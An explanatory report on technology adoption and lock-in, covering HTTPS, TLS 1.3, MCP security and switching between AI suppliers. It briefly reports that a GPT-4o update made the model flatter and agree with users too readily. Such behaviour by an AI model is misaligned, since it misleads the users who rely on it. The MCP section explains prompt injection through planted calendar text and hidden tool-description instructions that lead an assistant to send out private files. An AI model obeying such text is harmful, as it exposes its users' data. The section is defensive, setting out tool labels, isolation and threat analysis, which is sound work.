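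The old "not secure" label appeared only after the browser had connected, and never appeared during a quick redirect. The new warning comes before the connection, though users can still continue. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt*, reports that Chrome asks again about a site only if the user hasn't visited it for at least two weeks. Local addresses are exempt. Nearly 95% of desktop users see no warning in a given week, and fewer than 1% see three or more. Google says Chrome is the first browser to show this kind of warning to all users by default.

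Few people had chosen such warnings for themselves. Firefox has offered a similar mode for years, but only about two million users have ever turned it on, and about a third of them turned it off again. For comparison, more than 140 million Firefox users contributed data to the 2025 study.

### Why websites moved faster than telephone networks

The start of the delay depends on what counts as a workable alternative. HTTPS was workable for online shops in the 1990s, but for a hobby site it was arguably not worth its price until Let's Encrypt began issuing certificates in 2015. From then, encrypted pages took little more than a year to reach half of desktop Chrome's page loads and about five years to reach 95%.

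Websites switched this quickly mainly because each one could benefit from HTTPS without waiting for the others. Browsers had supported it since the 1990s, so a site that switched immediately protected almost all its visitors. In Farrell and Saloner's terms, there was little excess inertia. The networks between browsers and websites did not have to change either, because they normally just carry the data, whereas old telephone networks drop a call's digital signature.

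Sites did depend on one another in one respect, because browsers stop an encrypted page from loading scripts over plain HTTP and large sites take material from many suppliers. Felt and colleagues found that the Washington Post's homepage made 262 requests to 41 sources. A newspaper could therefore lose income if it switched before its advertising supplier did.

Once switching to encryption cost a site almost nothing, the few companies that make nearly all browsers could push the remaining sites to switch. Some browsers, including Chrome, Microsoft's Edge and Brave, share code. Browsers also update automatically, so changes reach software that people already have, whereas the Wi-Fi Alliance's certification mark affected only new products. No company had similar power over telephone networks.

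Inattention may explain some of the last delays. Before changing the default, Google contacted the companies responsible for the most HTTP page visits. Thompson and colleagues report that for many of them the switch was not especially hard, but they had not given it attention.

### Equipment that blocked TLS 1.3

Browser makers had much less control over the next upgrade. TLS 1.3, a faster and more secure version of the protocol, was nearly finished by mid-2017, but some connections failed when browsers tried to use it. The cause was middleboxes, devices that sit between a browser and a website and inspect traffic, often for a company's security department. Some blocked messages that didn't look like the versions of TLS they were built to handle.

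Browser makers had met a similar problem with TLS 1.2, when some servers dropped the connection if they received an unfamiliar version number instead of choosing an older version. Cloudflare's *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet* describes how browsers got round this by trying again with TLS 1.1, then 1.0, then the even older SSL 3.0. This kept websites working, but an attacker could interrupt the first attempts to force a browser onto the oldest version, which is known as a downgrade attack. In 2014 researchers published POODLE, an attack that exploited this. *TLS 1.3 and Version Intolerance* recounts how engineers then had to standardise another fix for the problem their workaround had created.

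To avoid repeating that, the designers measured the failures and changed the appearance of the new protocol, TLS 1.3. In October 2017, Eric Rescorla, the editor of the standard, reported early results from three companies. TLS 1.3 caused almost no extra failures for Facebook, about 1.5% for Firefox and about 3.4% for Chrome. The companies tested different groups of users in different ways, so the figures are not directly comparable.

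*Preliminary data on Firefox TLS 1.3 Middlebox experiment* (Rescorla, 2017) describes a larger Firefox test with clearer results. About 160,000 browsers each tried to reach the same Google address with three versions of the protocol. Each version got five attempts and counted as successful if at least one worked.

| Version | Browsers that failed to connect |
|---|---|
| TLS 1.2 | 1.58% |
| Draft of TLS 1.3 | 2.9% |
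| Draft of TLS 1.3 made to resemble TLS 1.2 | 1.63% |

The original draft therefore cut off about 13 more browsers in every thousand. Even this small increase is a problem for browser makers, because a user whose favourite site stops working after an update will probably blame the browser. The difference between the disguised version and TLS 1.2 was small enough to be due to chance.

The disguise makes a new connection look like a resumed one. In earlier versions of TLS, the server normally sent its certificate unencrypted, but left it out when a browser resumed a recent session. TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate, so middleboxes can't detect it. To make its apparent absence look normal, the designers filled the obsolete session ID field with a meaningless value. This made the protocol less tidy but didn't weaken its security.

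Chrome and Firefox turned on TLS 1.3 by default in the first half of 2018. That May, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reported that 5–6% of its connections used the new version, up from 0.06% in December 2017. By August 2019, 30% of Chrome's connections used it, according to IETF (2019), the internet standards body that publishes TLS. More people used TLS 1.3 in its first five months as a standard than had used TLS 1.2 in its first five years.

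Some faults remained. Benjamin (2017), in *Additional TLS 1.3 results from Chrome*, found that the settings pages of certain Canon printers stopped working. A component in the printers already used the number 40 for its own feature, and the TLS 1.3 draft had assigned that number to something else. Canon planned a fix, but people rarely update printer software. Changing the new protocol was easier, so the final standard uses the number 51.

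Middleboxes also delayed a safety feature. A TLS 1.3 server that is asked to use an older version puts a marker in its reply so that the browser can detect a downgrade attack. Some middleboxes copied this marker into connections they had legitimately moved to an older version, which would have set off false alarms. Chrome at first enforced the check only in part, and makers such as Cisco and Palo Alto Networks had to update their products before Chrome could extend enforcement.

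### Sending nonsense on purpose

TLS already required servers to ignore any option they didn't recognise. But for years browsers sent only familiar options, so a manufacturer could break this rule without noticing. Engineers call this ossification, meaning that a part of the protocol that was meant to be flexible becomes fixed because nobody uses the flexibility.

David Benjamin, an engineer on Chrome, proposed a remedy called GREASE (Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility). It reserves a set of numbers that will never mean anything, and a browser adds some of them at random to the lists in its opening message. A correctly built server ignores them, but a faulty one fails as soon as somebody tests it with that browser, so its maker has to fix the mistake before selling it. Without GREASE, the fault might appear only years later, when a real new option arrives and thousands of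 the servers are in use.

GREASE works best when a popular browser adopts it from the start. If only a little-known browser sent the extra numbers, manufacturers could ignore the complaints. A careless manufacturer could also program its device to accept the reserved numbers but still reject genuinely new ones.

It also tests only the kinds of change its designers thought of. Adding a few short numbers to a message does not show whether equipment can handle a much longer one. In 2024 Chrome 124 turned on a form of encryption meant to resist future quantum computers, which made the browser's opening message too long for a single packet. Some firewalls failed when the pieces arrived in the wrong order. Versa Networks, which makes one of the affected products, advised customers to turn the new encryption off until it released a fix in March 2025.

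### Gatekeepers, small sites and false confidence

The companies that pushed the web towards HTTPS had no public mandate. Google owns both the most popular browser and the most popular search engine, and it used both to put pressure on other websites. A site owner who thought encryption unnecessary had nowhere to appeal. But browser makers had to avoid annoying their users, which probably made them cautious. Google took more than nine years to go from Chrome's first warnings about passwords to a warning before every unencrypted public site.

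Kerschbaumer and colleagues oppose blocking HTTP completely because it would "bury valuable content forever" on old sites that nobody maintains. They suggest a transitional exemption under which browsers would still open HTTP sites created before a fixed date but refuse newer ones. However, it is difficult to find out how old a site is without monitoring what people visit. *Securing the Web with HSTS-Enforced* instead proposes letting a site's operator declare, through a protected record, that the site needs HTTP. The browser would then open it without asking the user to judge the risk.

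Small sites can get certificates for free, but an owner whose hosting company does not handle renewals has to set them up, and visitors see an alarming error page if a renewal fails. This gives owners a reason to move to a large platform. The web has also come to depend on Let's Encrypt, which served 762 million websites in 2025, up from 492 million a year earlier, according to ISRG's annual report. A long failure there would be serious because its certificates expire quickly, although other authorities can use the same open protocol for automatic renewal.

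HTTPS protects people from attackers on the network between them and a website, but not from a dishonest website owner. As Sophos points out, Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls the domain name. A fraudster who registers a name resembling a bank's can therefore get a valid certificate for it. The victim's password is then encrypted in transit, but the fraudster still receives it.

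## The Model Context Protocol for connecting AI to tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a set of rules for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, such as calendars, databases and flight searches. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released it in November 2024, and rival developers soon adopted it. The first version did not require servers to check who was using them. The maintainers added rules for these checks within five months, but in 2026 researchers still found thousands of MCP servers on the internet that anyone could use without logging in.

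### One tool call from start to finish

MCP has three roles. The host is the application the user sees, such as a chat program. The client is a connector inside the host, and the server is a separate program that offers tools. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), uses a travel assistant as its example. A search for flights might go like this.

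1. The user asks the assistant, which is the host, for flights to Lisbon next week.
2. The client asks the server for a list of its tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs.
3. The host passes the user's request and the list to the AI model. The model picks the flight search and fills in the city and dates.
4. The client sends this choice to the server as an MCP message.
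5. The server runs the search and sends the results back to the client.
6. The host adds the results to the text the model is working from. The model then answers the user or calls another tool, perhaps one that looks up visa rules.

MCP covers the messages between client and server, but not the format of the host's requests to the model, and that format differs between model suppliers.

A server can run on the user's computer, where the host starts it and outsiders normally can't reach it. It can also run on a remote machine and take requests over the internet. Remote servers often act on a user's email, files or payments, so it matters who is sending the requests.

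A shared protocol avoids duplicate work. Connecting ten hosts to 100 services separately would take 1,000 connectors, but with MCP it takes only ten clients and 100 servers. The protocol also creates a network effect, since every new server makes all the hosts more useful.

### From one company to an industry standard

An Ars Technica headline from April 2025, cited in the NSA guidance, described MCP as bringing "fierce rivals together". According to the Model Context Protocol blog, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, which oversees many open-source projects. MCP Playground's *MCP 2026 Roadmap* lists OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg among the Agentic AI Foundation's top-tier members.

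Anthropic's rivals also help write the rules. The core maintainers, who approve changes, include an engineer from OpenAI. But Anthropic has kept some influence. Lead maintainers can veto decisions to retire a feature, and the two who announced the July 2026 version have both worked at Anthropic.

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code that developers use to build clients and servers. That was four times as many as at the start of the year. The release announcement from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project put the figure at "close to half-a-billion".

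Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use MCP. A company's automated systems may download the same kit many times a day, while a single download can run a server with a million users. Download counts also don't show which version of MCP a server follows or whether it has a login. Server counts are far smaller than download counts. Anthropic's directory listed just over 950 servers in July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) reports that the project's central registry had nearly 2,000 in November 2025.

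### Five versions in 21 months

The first MCP specification, from November 2024, set no login requirements for remote servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects this to MCP's origins as a tool for local use. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), a guide on the foundation's website, describes the original setting as one application communicating with one program on the same computer. Like SS7's missing authentication, the omission suited the conditions of the time, but within months companies began to run MCP servers on the internet.

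The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for March 2025 lists new rules for authorization, which determine what a party may do. The rules use OAuth 2.1, the latest version of a common login method. OAuth lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. The user logs in on the service's own page and approves the access, and the program receives a token, a string of characters that it sends with each later request. MCP clients also had to use a one-time secret, so that anyone who intercepts the reply to a login can't exchange it for a token.

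The next problem was that a token, the credential a client uses to access a server, could work on servers it wasn't meant for. Suppose an assistant connects to both an honest calendar server and a malicious recipe server. If the recipe server got hold of a token that the calendar server accepts, it could read the user's appointments. Under the Model Context Protocol (2025) changes of June 2025, the client must name the server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens issued for other servers.

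The fourth version dealt with how login services recognise clients. Many services had let any program register automatically by supplying its own name and the address where the service should send the user's login code. The Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog for November 2025 instead recommends using a web address as the client's identifier. The client's maker publishes its details at that address, and the login service looks them up. An impostor can copy a well-known program's name but can't easily publish a document on that program's website.

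Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* lists what changed in the July 2026 version. An MCP client may deal with many login services, and a dishonest one could try to trick it into handing over a code that an honest one had issued. The client must now check which service sent a reply, if the reply includes that information, before using the code. It must also keep its credentials for each service separate. The new version deprecated automatic registration, which means it still works but new software shouldn't use it. The maintainers promised at least twelve months' notice before removing a deprecated feature.

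Most of this was already known before MCP. The rule that ties a token to one server comes from an internet standard published in 2020, more than four years before MCP. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the July changes apply long-established practices and introduce no fundamentally new ideas. The main exception is the registration method of November 2025, which relies on a standard that is still a draft. Safer methods for remote servers that hold private data were therefore mostly available from the start, though MCP's developers still had to adapt them to a system with many clients and servers that have no prior relationship.

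### What is still optional

The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), make authorization optional. A developer can publish a server that anyone can use and still comply with the specification. The strict requirements apply only to developers who choose to control access.

| Rule in the July 2026 version | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Control who may use the server | Servers | Optional |
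| Use MCP's OAuth rules to control access over the internet | Clients and servers | Recommended |
| Name the intended server when asking for a token | Clients | Required |
| Reject tokens issued for another server | Servers | Required |
| Put the login service's identity in its reply | Login services | Recommended |
| Check that identity if the reply includes it | Clients | Required |

Letting developers decide whether to require a login is reasonable for some servers. A server that gives out weather forecasts has nothing to protect, and one that runs on the user's own computer can get its credentials directly from that computer. But the specification makes no exception for servers connected to sensitive data, such as a company's customer records, so a developer who forgets to add a login to one of these breaks no rule.

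The identity check in the last two rows lets the client continue if a login service leaves out its identity and never announced that it would include it. This keeps older services working, but the check doesn't protect the client when it uses them. The maintainers expect to require the identity in a later version.

Requirements don't always change what developers do, either. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, says many developers still don't implement the June 2025 rules that tie each token to one server. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but its claim fits what researchers found when they tested live servers.

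### What researchers found on live servers

Zhou and colleagues searched for remote MCP servers with two search engines that index machines connected to the internet. They found 28,715 candidate addresses, sent each one MCP's opening message and kept the 7,973 that returned a valid response. They checked 100 of these by hand, and 99 were MCP servers.

Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) offered their tools without authentication. Another 29% used a fixed key or token, which works like a shared password, and 30.45% used OAuth.

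The first figure is less alarming than it looks, because most of the unprotected servers that Zhou and colleagues examined in a random selection were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database, which let any visitor search more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many servers they selected, so readers can't estimate how many of the 3,233 put people at risk. The search engines also miss servers on private networks, where companies may keep their most valuable data.

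For a closer look, Zhou and colleagues started with the 1,118 servers that used OAuth and let clients register automatically, since they could test these without making arrangements with each operator. They removed duplicates, servers that failed to respond, servers with strict company access controls and a few other cases, which left 119. All 119 had at least one flaw, and together they had 325.

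The most common flaw, found on 114 of the 119 servers, let an anonymous applicant use automatic registration to register any return address. An attacker who persuaded a user to approve a login could then have the resulting code sent to their own machine. On 81 servers, a client could skip or weaken the one-time secret. On 72, the approval page did not show where the login code would go. Zhou and colleagues reported the serious problems to the operators, and nine of those problems received entries in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities.

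These results don't show that every MCP server with a login is flawed. The 119 servers make up 5% of the OAuth servers in the survey, and all of them used the registration method that caused the most trouble. Zhou and colleagues also had to exclude 316 servers because of strict company access controls, and those were probably better protected than average.

Such flaws are not unique to MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 ordinary OAuth login services, which found that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. The one-time secret could be bypassed on 43% of the services that supported it. The corresponding figure for the MCP servers was higher, at 68%, but the earlier study shows that developers often make mistakes with OAuth even without a new protocol.

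Zhou and colleagues suspect that the specification changed so quickly that developers built only what they needed to get connected. This is plausible, but their data can't confirm it because they did not break the results down by version. A server without a login could date from November 2024, or somebody could have built it last month and left the login out. They also report that the specification only recommends some of the missing protections, such as limits on return addresses, so an up-to-date server could still lack them.

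A second study, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), came out in August. It combined eleven sources, including code-sharing sites and MCP directories, and confirmed 640 servers over four rounds in July. Padilla then tested 414 of them by using their tools and found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, some of which could expose a database or a company's internal systems.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
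|---|---|---|
| Where they looked | Two search engines for internet-connected machines | Eleven sources, including code-sharing sites and directories |
| Servers confirmed | 7,973 | 640 |
| Share without OAuth | 69.55% of 7,973 | 91.8% of 414 |
| Servers tested in depth | 119 | 414 |
| Main target of the tests | Flaws in OAuth logins | Flaws in how servers run their tools |
| Flaws found | 325 | 68 |

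Padilla's 91.8% should be compared with 69.55% in the earlier study from May, not with 40.55%. Padilla counted servers without OAuth, which can include servers protected by a fixed key, and the 69.55% combines servers with no authentication and those with fixed keys. The remaining gap may reflect where each study looked rather than a collapse in security, since code-sharing sites probably have more hobby projects.

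Padilla also found that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in the third round had disappeared three days later. Some operators may have fixed or withdrawn their servers, and others may have been running brief experiments. Wi-Fi equipment is replaced far more slowly, and a household might keep the same router for ten years. An insecure server that disappears within a week does not become part of a lasting installed base, although its developer may copy the same code into the next one.

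### Twelve months' notice

Before July 2026, MCP had no formal policy for removing features, according to Jaiswal. Model Context Protocol's *Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* now requires a feature to stay deprecated for at least twelve months before removal, counted from the release of the first version that marks it as deprecated. The maintainers can shorten this to ninety days if a security problem can't be fixed without removing the feature, and either attackers are exploiting the feature or a security warning about it has been published.

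Features can stay deprecated for much longer than the twelve-month minimum. MCP's original method for remote connections has been deprecated since March 2025, but it was still in the July 2026 specification. The project's register of deprecated features listed no removals at that point (Model Context Protocol, 2026). SDK makers may continue to support a feature even after it is removed.

Automatic registration shows how this affects safety. The maintainers recommended a better replacement in November 2025 and deprecated automatic registration in July 2026. The twelve months end in late July 2027, and the maintainers can only remove it in the next version after that. The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated in November 2026, plans releases for March and September 2027, so automatic registration will remain in the specification until at least September, nearly two years after the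 maintainers recommended the replacement. The emergency rule probably doesn't help, because a login service can keep automatic registration and fix its main flaw by refusing return addresses it has no reason to trust.

The maintainers have moved faster when they wanted to. Until July 2026, a client had to open a session with a server before it could use any tools, and the server had to keep a record of that client. This was awkward for companies that spread their traffic over many machines. The July version removed sessions without any deprecation period, as the software company Zuplo observes. Operators who relied on sessions had to rewrite parts of their servers. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) describes the effect on the advertising industry.

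This shows that MCP's installed base was not yet too large to disrupt. The maintainers made the change mainly so that servers would be easier to run at large scale, and they did not make logins compulsory at the same time. In its May announcement, the project also said that such breaking changes are not meant to be the norm (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Developers will welcome the stability, but it makes a similarly abrupt change for security less likely.

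Old and new versions will also be in use at the same time. According to a release note reproduced in openclaweco's *MCP*, the previous version may stay in use "for an undetermined amount of time". Developers can test an SDK against a shared set of checks before releasing it, and each new rule needs its own check before it can become final. This should catch some faults early, as GREASE does for browsers, but servers that are already running don't have to be tested.

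AI might make some changes less disruptive. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about software interfaces, discusses the suggestion that changing an MCP tool isn't a breaking change, because a model can read the new description and adapt, much as a person copes with a redesigned website. The blog concludes that there is no simple yes-or-no answer. The idea seems to have limited value for safety, because although a model may cope with a renamed tool, ordinary software handles the login and has to match names and addresses exactly.

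### The NSA's comparison with the early web

The NSA published its guidance on MCP in May 2026, when the November 2025 version of the protocol was current. The agency calls MCP the de facto standard for connecting AI services and says its adoption has moved faster than its security has developed. It compares MCP to early web protocols because MCP's designers left a lot unspecified, which gave developers freedom but made it unclear how to use the protocol safely.

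Some of the NSA's criticisms of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) concern access. The protocol does not require a server to identify whose request it is handling, and it has no standard way to let one user only read records while another can also delete them. The specification recommends that tokens expire but doesn't require it, so a stolen token may work for a long time. The NSA also warns that a server can change what it does after the user has approved it, often without requesting approval again. Because MCP leaves record-keeping to developers, a company may be unable to reconstruct what happened during an attack.

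The comparison with the web is fair for MCP's first version, but MCP has developed faster. It had its first login rules within five months and five versions in under 21 months. The July 2026 version also partly addressed the complaint that servers can send requests to clients as well as receive them. A server may now ask the user for something only while it is handling a request from that user's client, and a feature that let servers use the client's AI model is being phased out.

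However, people may take years to adopt a safer version once it is published, as with HTTPS and WPA. MCP's maintainers can write new rules quickly, but they don't run the servers. The NSA also notes that many popular MCP servers are no longer maintained, so those will stay out of date unless their users replace them or take over the code.

New versions are also arriving more slowly. The shortest gap between two versions was twelve weeks, in spring 2025, and the latest was eight months. The maintainers first aimed to release the next version in December 2026 but now plan to do so in March 2027, which would make that gap eight months too.

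In the coming months, MCP's maintainers plan to address a new weakness. The protocol's login rules assume that a person with a web browser is there to approve access, but an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision, may be working while its user is asleep or may pass part of the job to other agents. The roadmap acknowledges that servers often rely on pasted-in keys or long-lived credentials. The maintainers plan to give agents their own identities. They also plan to add a way for a client to prove that a token belongs to it, which would make stolen tokens much less useful.

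### Why a login does not stop prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model treats text from a tool as an instruction. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's appointments, and a stranger has sent an invitation whose description tells the assistant to forward the user's private files. When the assistant reads the description, it may forward the files. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains that language models can't reliably tell a user's instructions from ones an attacker has planted in a web page, an email or a calendar event.

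Every login in this example could work correctly. The calendar server is genuine, the user has approved access to it, and the token is valid only for that server. Authentication establishes who runs the server, but the danger comes from text that someone else wrote. A malicious server can also hide instructions in its tool descriptions, which the model reads before calling any of the tools.

The risk depends on which combination of tools the assistant has. The blog post uses a rule of thumb from the programmer Simon Willison, who calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out a "lethal trifecta". An assistant that can read web pages and send messages but can't see private data has nothing to leak. If the user then connects an email account, the assistant has all three abilities. MCP makes this easy because users routinely connect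 tools from several servers in one session. Each server may be harmless alone, and no single developer has to approve the combination.

MCP has had labels for its tools since March 2025. A server can label a tool as read-only, as able to delete things, or as dealing with the outside world. The host can use these labels to decide when to ask the user for permission, and it is supposed to assume the worst if a label is missing. But many servers leave the labels out, and hosts differ in how cautiously they respond. A dishonest server can also label a tool as read-only and delete files anyway. The maintainers describe the labels as hints and advise developers who need a guarantee to restrict what the tool can do, for example by blocking its network access.

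Another defence is to keep risky tools apart. *MCP Colors* (Willison, 2025) describes Tim Kellogg's proposal to mark each tool red if it may bring in untrusted text and blue if it can do something critical. The agent then avoids using both colours together. This doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, but somebody has to label every tool correctly. It also prevents useful work, since an assistant that reads incoming email could no longer pay a legitimate bill that arrives that way.

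The NSA similarly recommends treating the output of every tool as untrusted and running tools in isolated environments. These measures limit the damage, but they don't make the model better at telling data from instructions. According to the blog post, developers who build autonomous agents see confirmation requests as a nuisance and prefer to restrict the agent's environment, while large companies want more labels than MCP has.

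### Lock-in or an ordinary lag

Missing logins look more like neglect than lock-in. Login methods were already known, and MCP had rules for them from March 2025, only about 14 months before the first survey came out. An operator can usually add a login without waiting for other operators, and it protects that operator's data at once. Many of the servers without logins had no data worth protecting, so adding one may not have been worthwhile.

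Automatic registration has more in common with the older cases. If a client maker drops it, its client can't connect to login services that don't support the replacement, and if a login service drops it, older clients can't connect to that service. So each side has a reason to keep the old method until the other has switched, and the maintainers kept it in the specification for this reason. If it is still common in 2029, two years after it could first be removed, that would be fairly good evidence of lock-in.

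Prompt injection does not meet the first test for lock-in, because there is no complete remedy for developers to adopt. MCP may still make a later remedy harder to introduce. For instance, if a remedy requires reliable labels on every tool, thousands of existing servers that lack them would have to be updated.

A few companies could speed up the repairs. Most people reach MCP servers through a host, much as they reach websites through a browser, so the makers of the most popular hosts could refuse to connect to servers that lack a login, or warn users about them. Anthropic and others that run directories could likewise decline to list these servers or add a warning. So far, according to the maintainers, most clients trust any server the user has installed.

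Better evidence should be easy to collect. Since July 2026, the specification has required every server to report which versions of MCP it supports when a client asks. Researchers could record those versions, separate demonstration servers from those with real data, and check the same servers again a year later. That would show whether operators are upgrading or old versions are staying in use.

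## Switching between AI model suppliers

Companies that build products on AI can use hosted or open-weight models. The developer of a hosted model runs it on servers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download and run the model. OpenAI's hosted models were the first to become widely popular, but other developers now share the market. Many companies use several suppliers and can move simple tasks between them almost immediately, though replacing a model built into a larger system may take months.

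### How often customers switch

The best-known figures on switching come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested heavily in Anthropic. Menlo surveyed 150 technical leaders for its July 2025 market update. Only 11% had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had changed nothing. Yet Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on models fell from 50% in late 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 32%.

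These results can both be right, because a leader in a growing market can lose share without losing customers. Menlo estimated the market at $3.5 billion in late 2024 and $8.4 billion in mid-2025. A supplier that held half of the smaller market, kept all of that business and won none of the growth would have 21% of the larger one.

Customers can also add a supplier without leaving their current one. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37% used five or more models, up from 29% a year earlier. *DoorDash等企业转用中国AI模型 大幅降低使用成本*, published by the Chinese financial site CFi.CN in July 2026, reported that most companies turning to Chinese models were mixing them with others. One exception was the startup Lindy, which dropped Anthropic completely for a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

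Companies can change their mixture of models quickly. In July 2026, a co-founder of the food delivery company DoorDash said that its automatic code reviewer sent simpler work to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5, which had been on general sale for less than a month. According to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*, this pair cost less and did better on DoorDash's own test than the two Anthropic models the company had been using.

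Economic theory gives reasons to expect one AI supplier to dominate and reasons to expect that none will. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes a loop in which more users give a developer more data, which improves its model and attracts more users. It also notes that rapid technical progress can stop any one supplier from becoming dominant. So far, progress seems to have had the stronger effect. In Arthur's model, each adopter chooses once, whereas a company that pays per request can choose again whenever a better AI model comes out.

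### What a customer has to change

The request format, which sets out how an application sends requests to a model, is usually the easiest part of switching. MCP leaves this format to each supplier, but OpenAI's format for chat requests became a de facto standard because so many developers had written software for it. Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot all accept it, as do popular programs for running open-weight models. A customer may have to change only a web address, an access key and the model name. OpenAI's early lead therefore helped its rivals, who could serve software written for OpenAI.

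Copies of OpenAI's format are sometimes incomplete. Anthropic has its own format but also accepts OpenAI's, mainly so that developers can test and compare models. Anthropic has warned in its documentation that when developers use OpenAI's format, it ignores a setting that makes a model's tool requests follow a fixed structure. Software that depended on the setting would lose a safeguard, although its requests to the model would still go through.

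Prompts, the written instructions for how a model should behave, take more work to adapt. A company refines them by trial and error on one model, and another model may respond differently to the same words. Suppose a company checks its customer service assistant on 400 sample conversations, and a person needs six minutes to judge each one. One round of checking takes 40 hours, and five rounds take 200. The samples may also be a poor test of the new model, since staff chose them to catch the old model's mistakes.

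DoorDash has given one of the few public estimates of how long a full switch takes. It told congressional investigators that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could stop using most of its other Chinese models almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had an interest in appearing flexible, because the investigators were worried about dependence. Even so, the gap between the two estimates suggests that switching time depends more on how a company uses a model than on who made it.

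For individual users, the assistant's stored memory of earlier conversations may be harder to give up. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that a person becomes dependent when an AI system can recall their shared history and the person can't. A user who has discussed their health with an assistant for two years would have to explain it all again to a new one. The argument is conceptual, and the paper has no data on switching. Some assistants can import a summary of a rival's stored memory, which makes switching easier, but it leaves out most of the original conversations.

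A coding agent, which writes and tests programs, uses a project's standing instructions, permissions and connections to other tools. MCP makes the connections easier to move. Several Chinese suppliers also accept requests in Anthropic's format, so a programmer can keep using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with a different company's model. Andreessen Horowitz still found that companies became more reluctant to switch once they had built agents, because they had put so much work into instructions and safeguards for a particular model.

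Cloud contracts can make switching to a cheaper model more expensive than staying with the current one. Large customers often commit to spending a minimum amount with a cloud company in return for a discount. Suppose a company must still spend $200,000 under such a contract and plans to use it all on a model sold through that cloud. A rival model costs $120,000 but is available only elsewhere. Unless the company has another use for the $200,000, switching raises its total bill to $320,000. Cloud companies reduce this problem when they sell models from several developers, because customers can then switch models without switching clouds.

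### Whether AI agents make switching cheaper

AI agents can do much of this work themselves. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that AI is pushing the cost of any measurable task towards zero. Rewriting a connector, converting a database and adapting 300 prompts are all measurable tasks. If they are right, the switching costs that protected older software companies should shrink, and an early lead should be worth less.

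Catalini and colleagues also argue that people's time for checking the results does not grow to match. Suppose a switch once took 300 hours of programming and 100 hours of checking. If an agent cuts the programming to 10 hours, the total falls from 400 hours to 110, and checking makes up 91% of it. A company could save more time by having another AI system do the checking, but they warn that this creates false confidence because AI systems can miss the same errors. They expect competition to push companies into using work that nobody has properly verified. Easier switching could therefore lead companies to change models more often and test each one less.

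Dependence may also shift from the software to the tools that produce it. In *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, Schieferdecker (2026) argues that as AI systems take over software development, control over the means of production becomes more important and creates new path dependencies. Agents use specifications, tests and records of past work in the next round of development. A company might use an agent to leave its database supplier and later find that only that agent can maintain the new system efficiently.

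Both arguments are mainly theoretical, and they are compatible. The coding platform Cursor offers some support for the second. Its maker, Anysphere, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot, which became public only when an independent developer identified the base. Programmers who had come to rely on Cursor were therefore using a model whose origin they had neither chosen nor been told. Anysphere could change suppliers more easily than its customers could change how they worked.

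### GPT-4o and the retirement of hosted models

The developer of a hosted model can change it for all users at once, which makes repairs fast but can also spread faults quickly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. Users didn't have to install anything, whereas owners of Wi-Fi equipment often had to update or replace it themselves.

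Businesses that buy access to hosted models usually get more stability. Suppliers offer dated versions that stay largely the same, and they give notice before retiring them. Anthropic, for instance, promises at least 60 days' notice. A customer can postpone a change, but only until the supplier retires the old version.

Users can also delay a model's retirement, as they did with GPT-4o. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users protested, some because they found the new model colder and others because they had come to regard GPT-4o as a companion. Within days, OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, although developers could still use it through OpenAI's API at that point.

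OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. Only subscribers could select the model, so the figure understates its popularity among people who had the choice. It could also represent about 800,000 people, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

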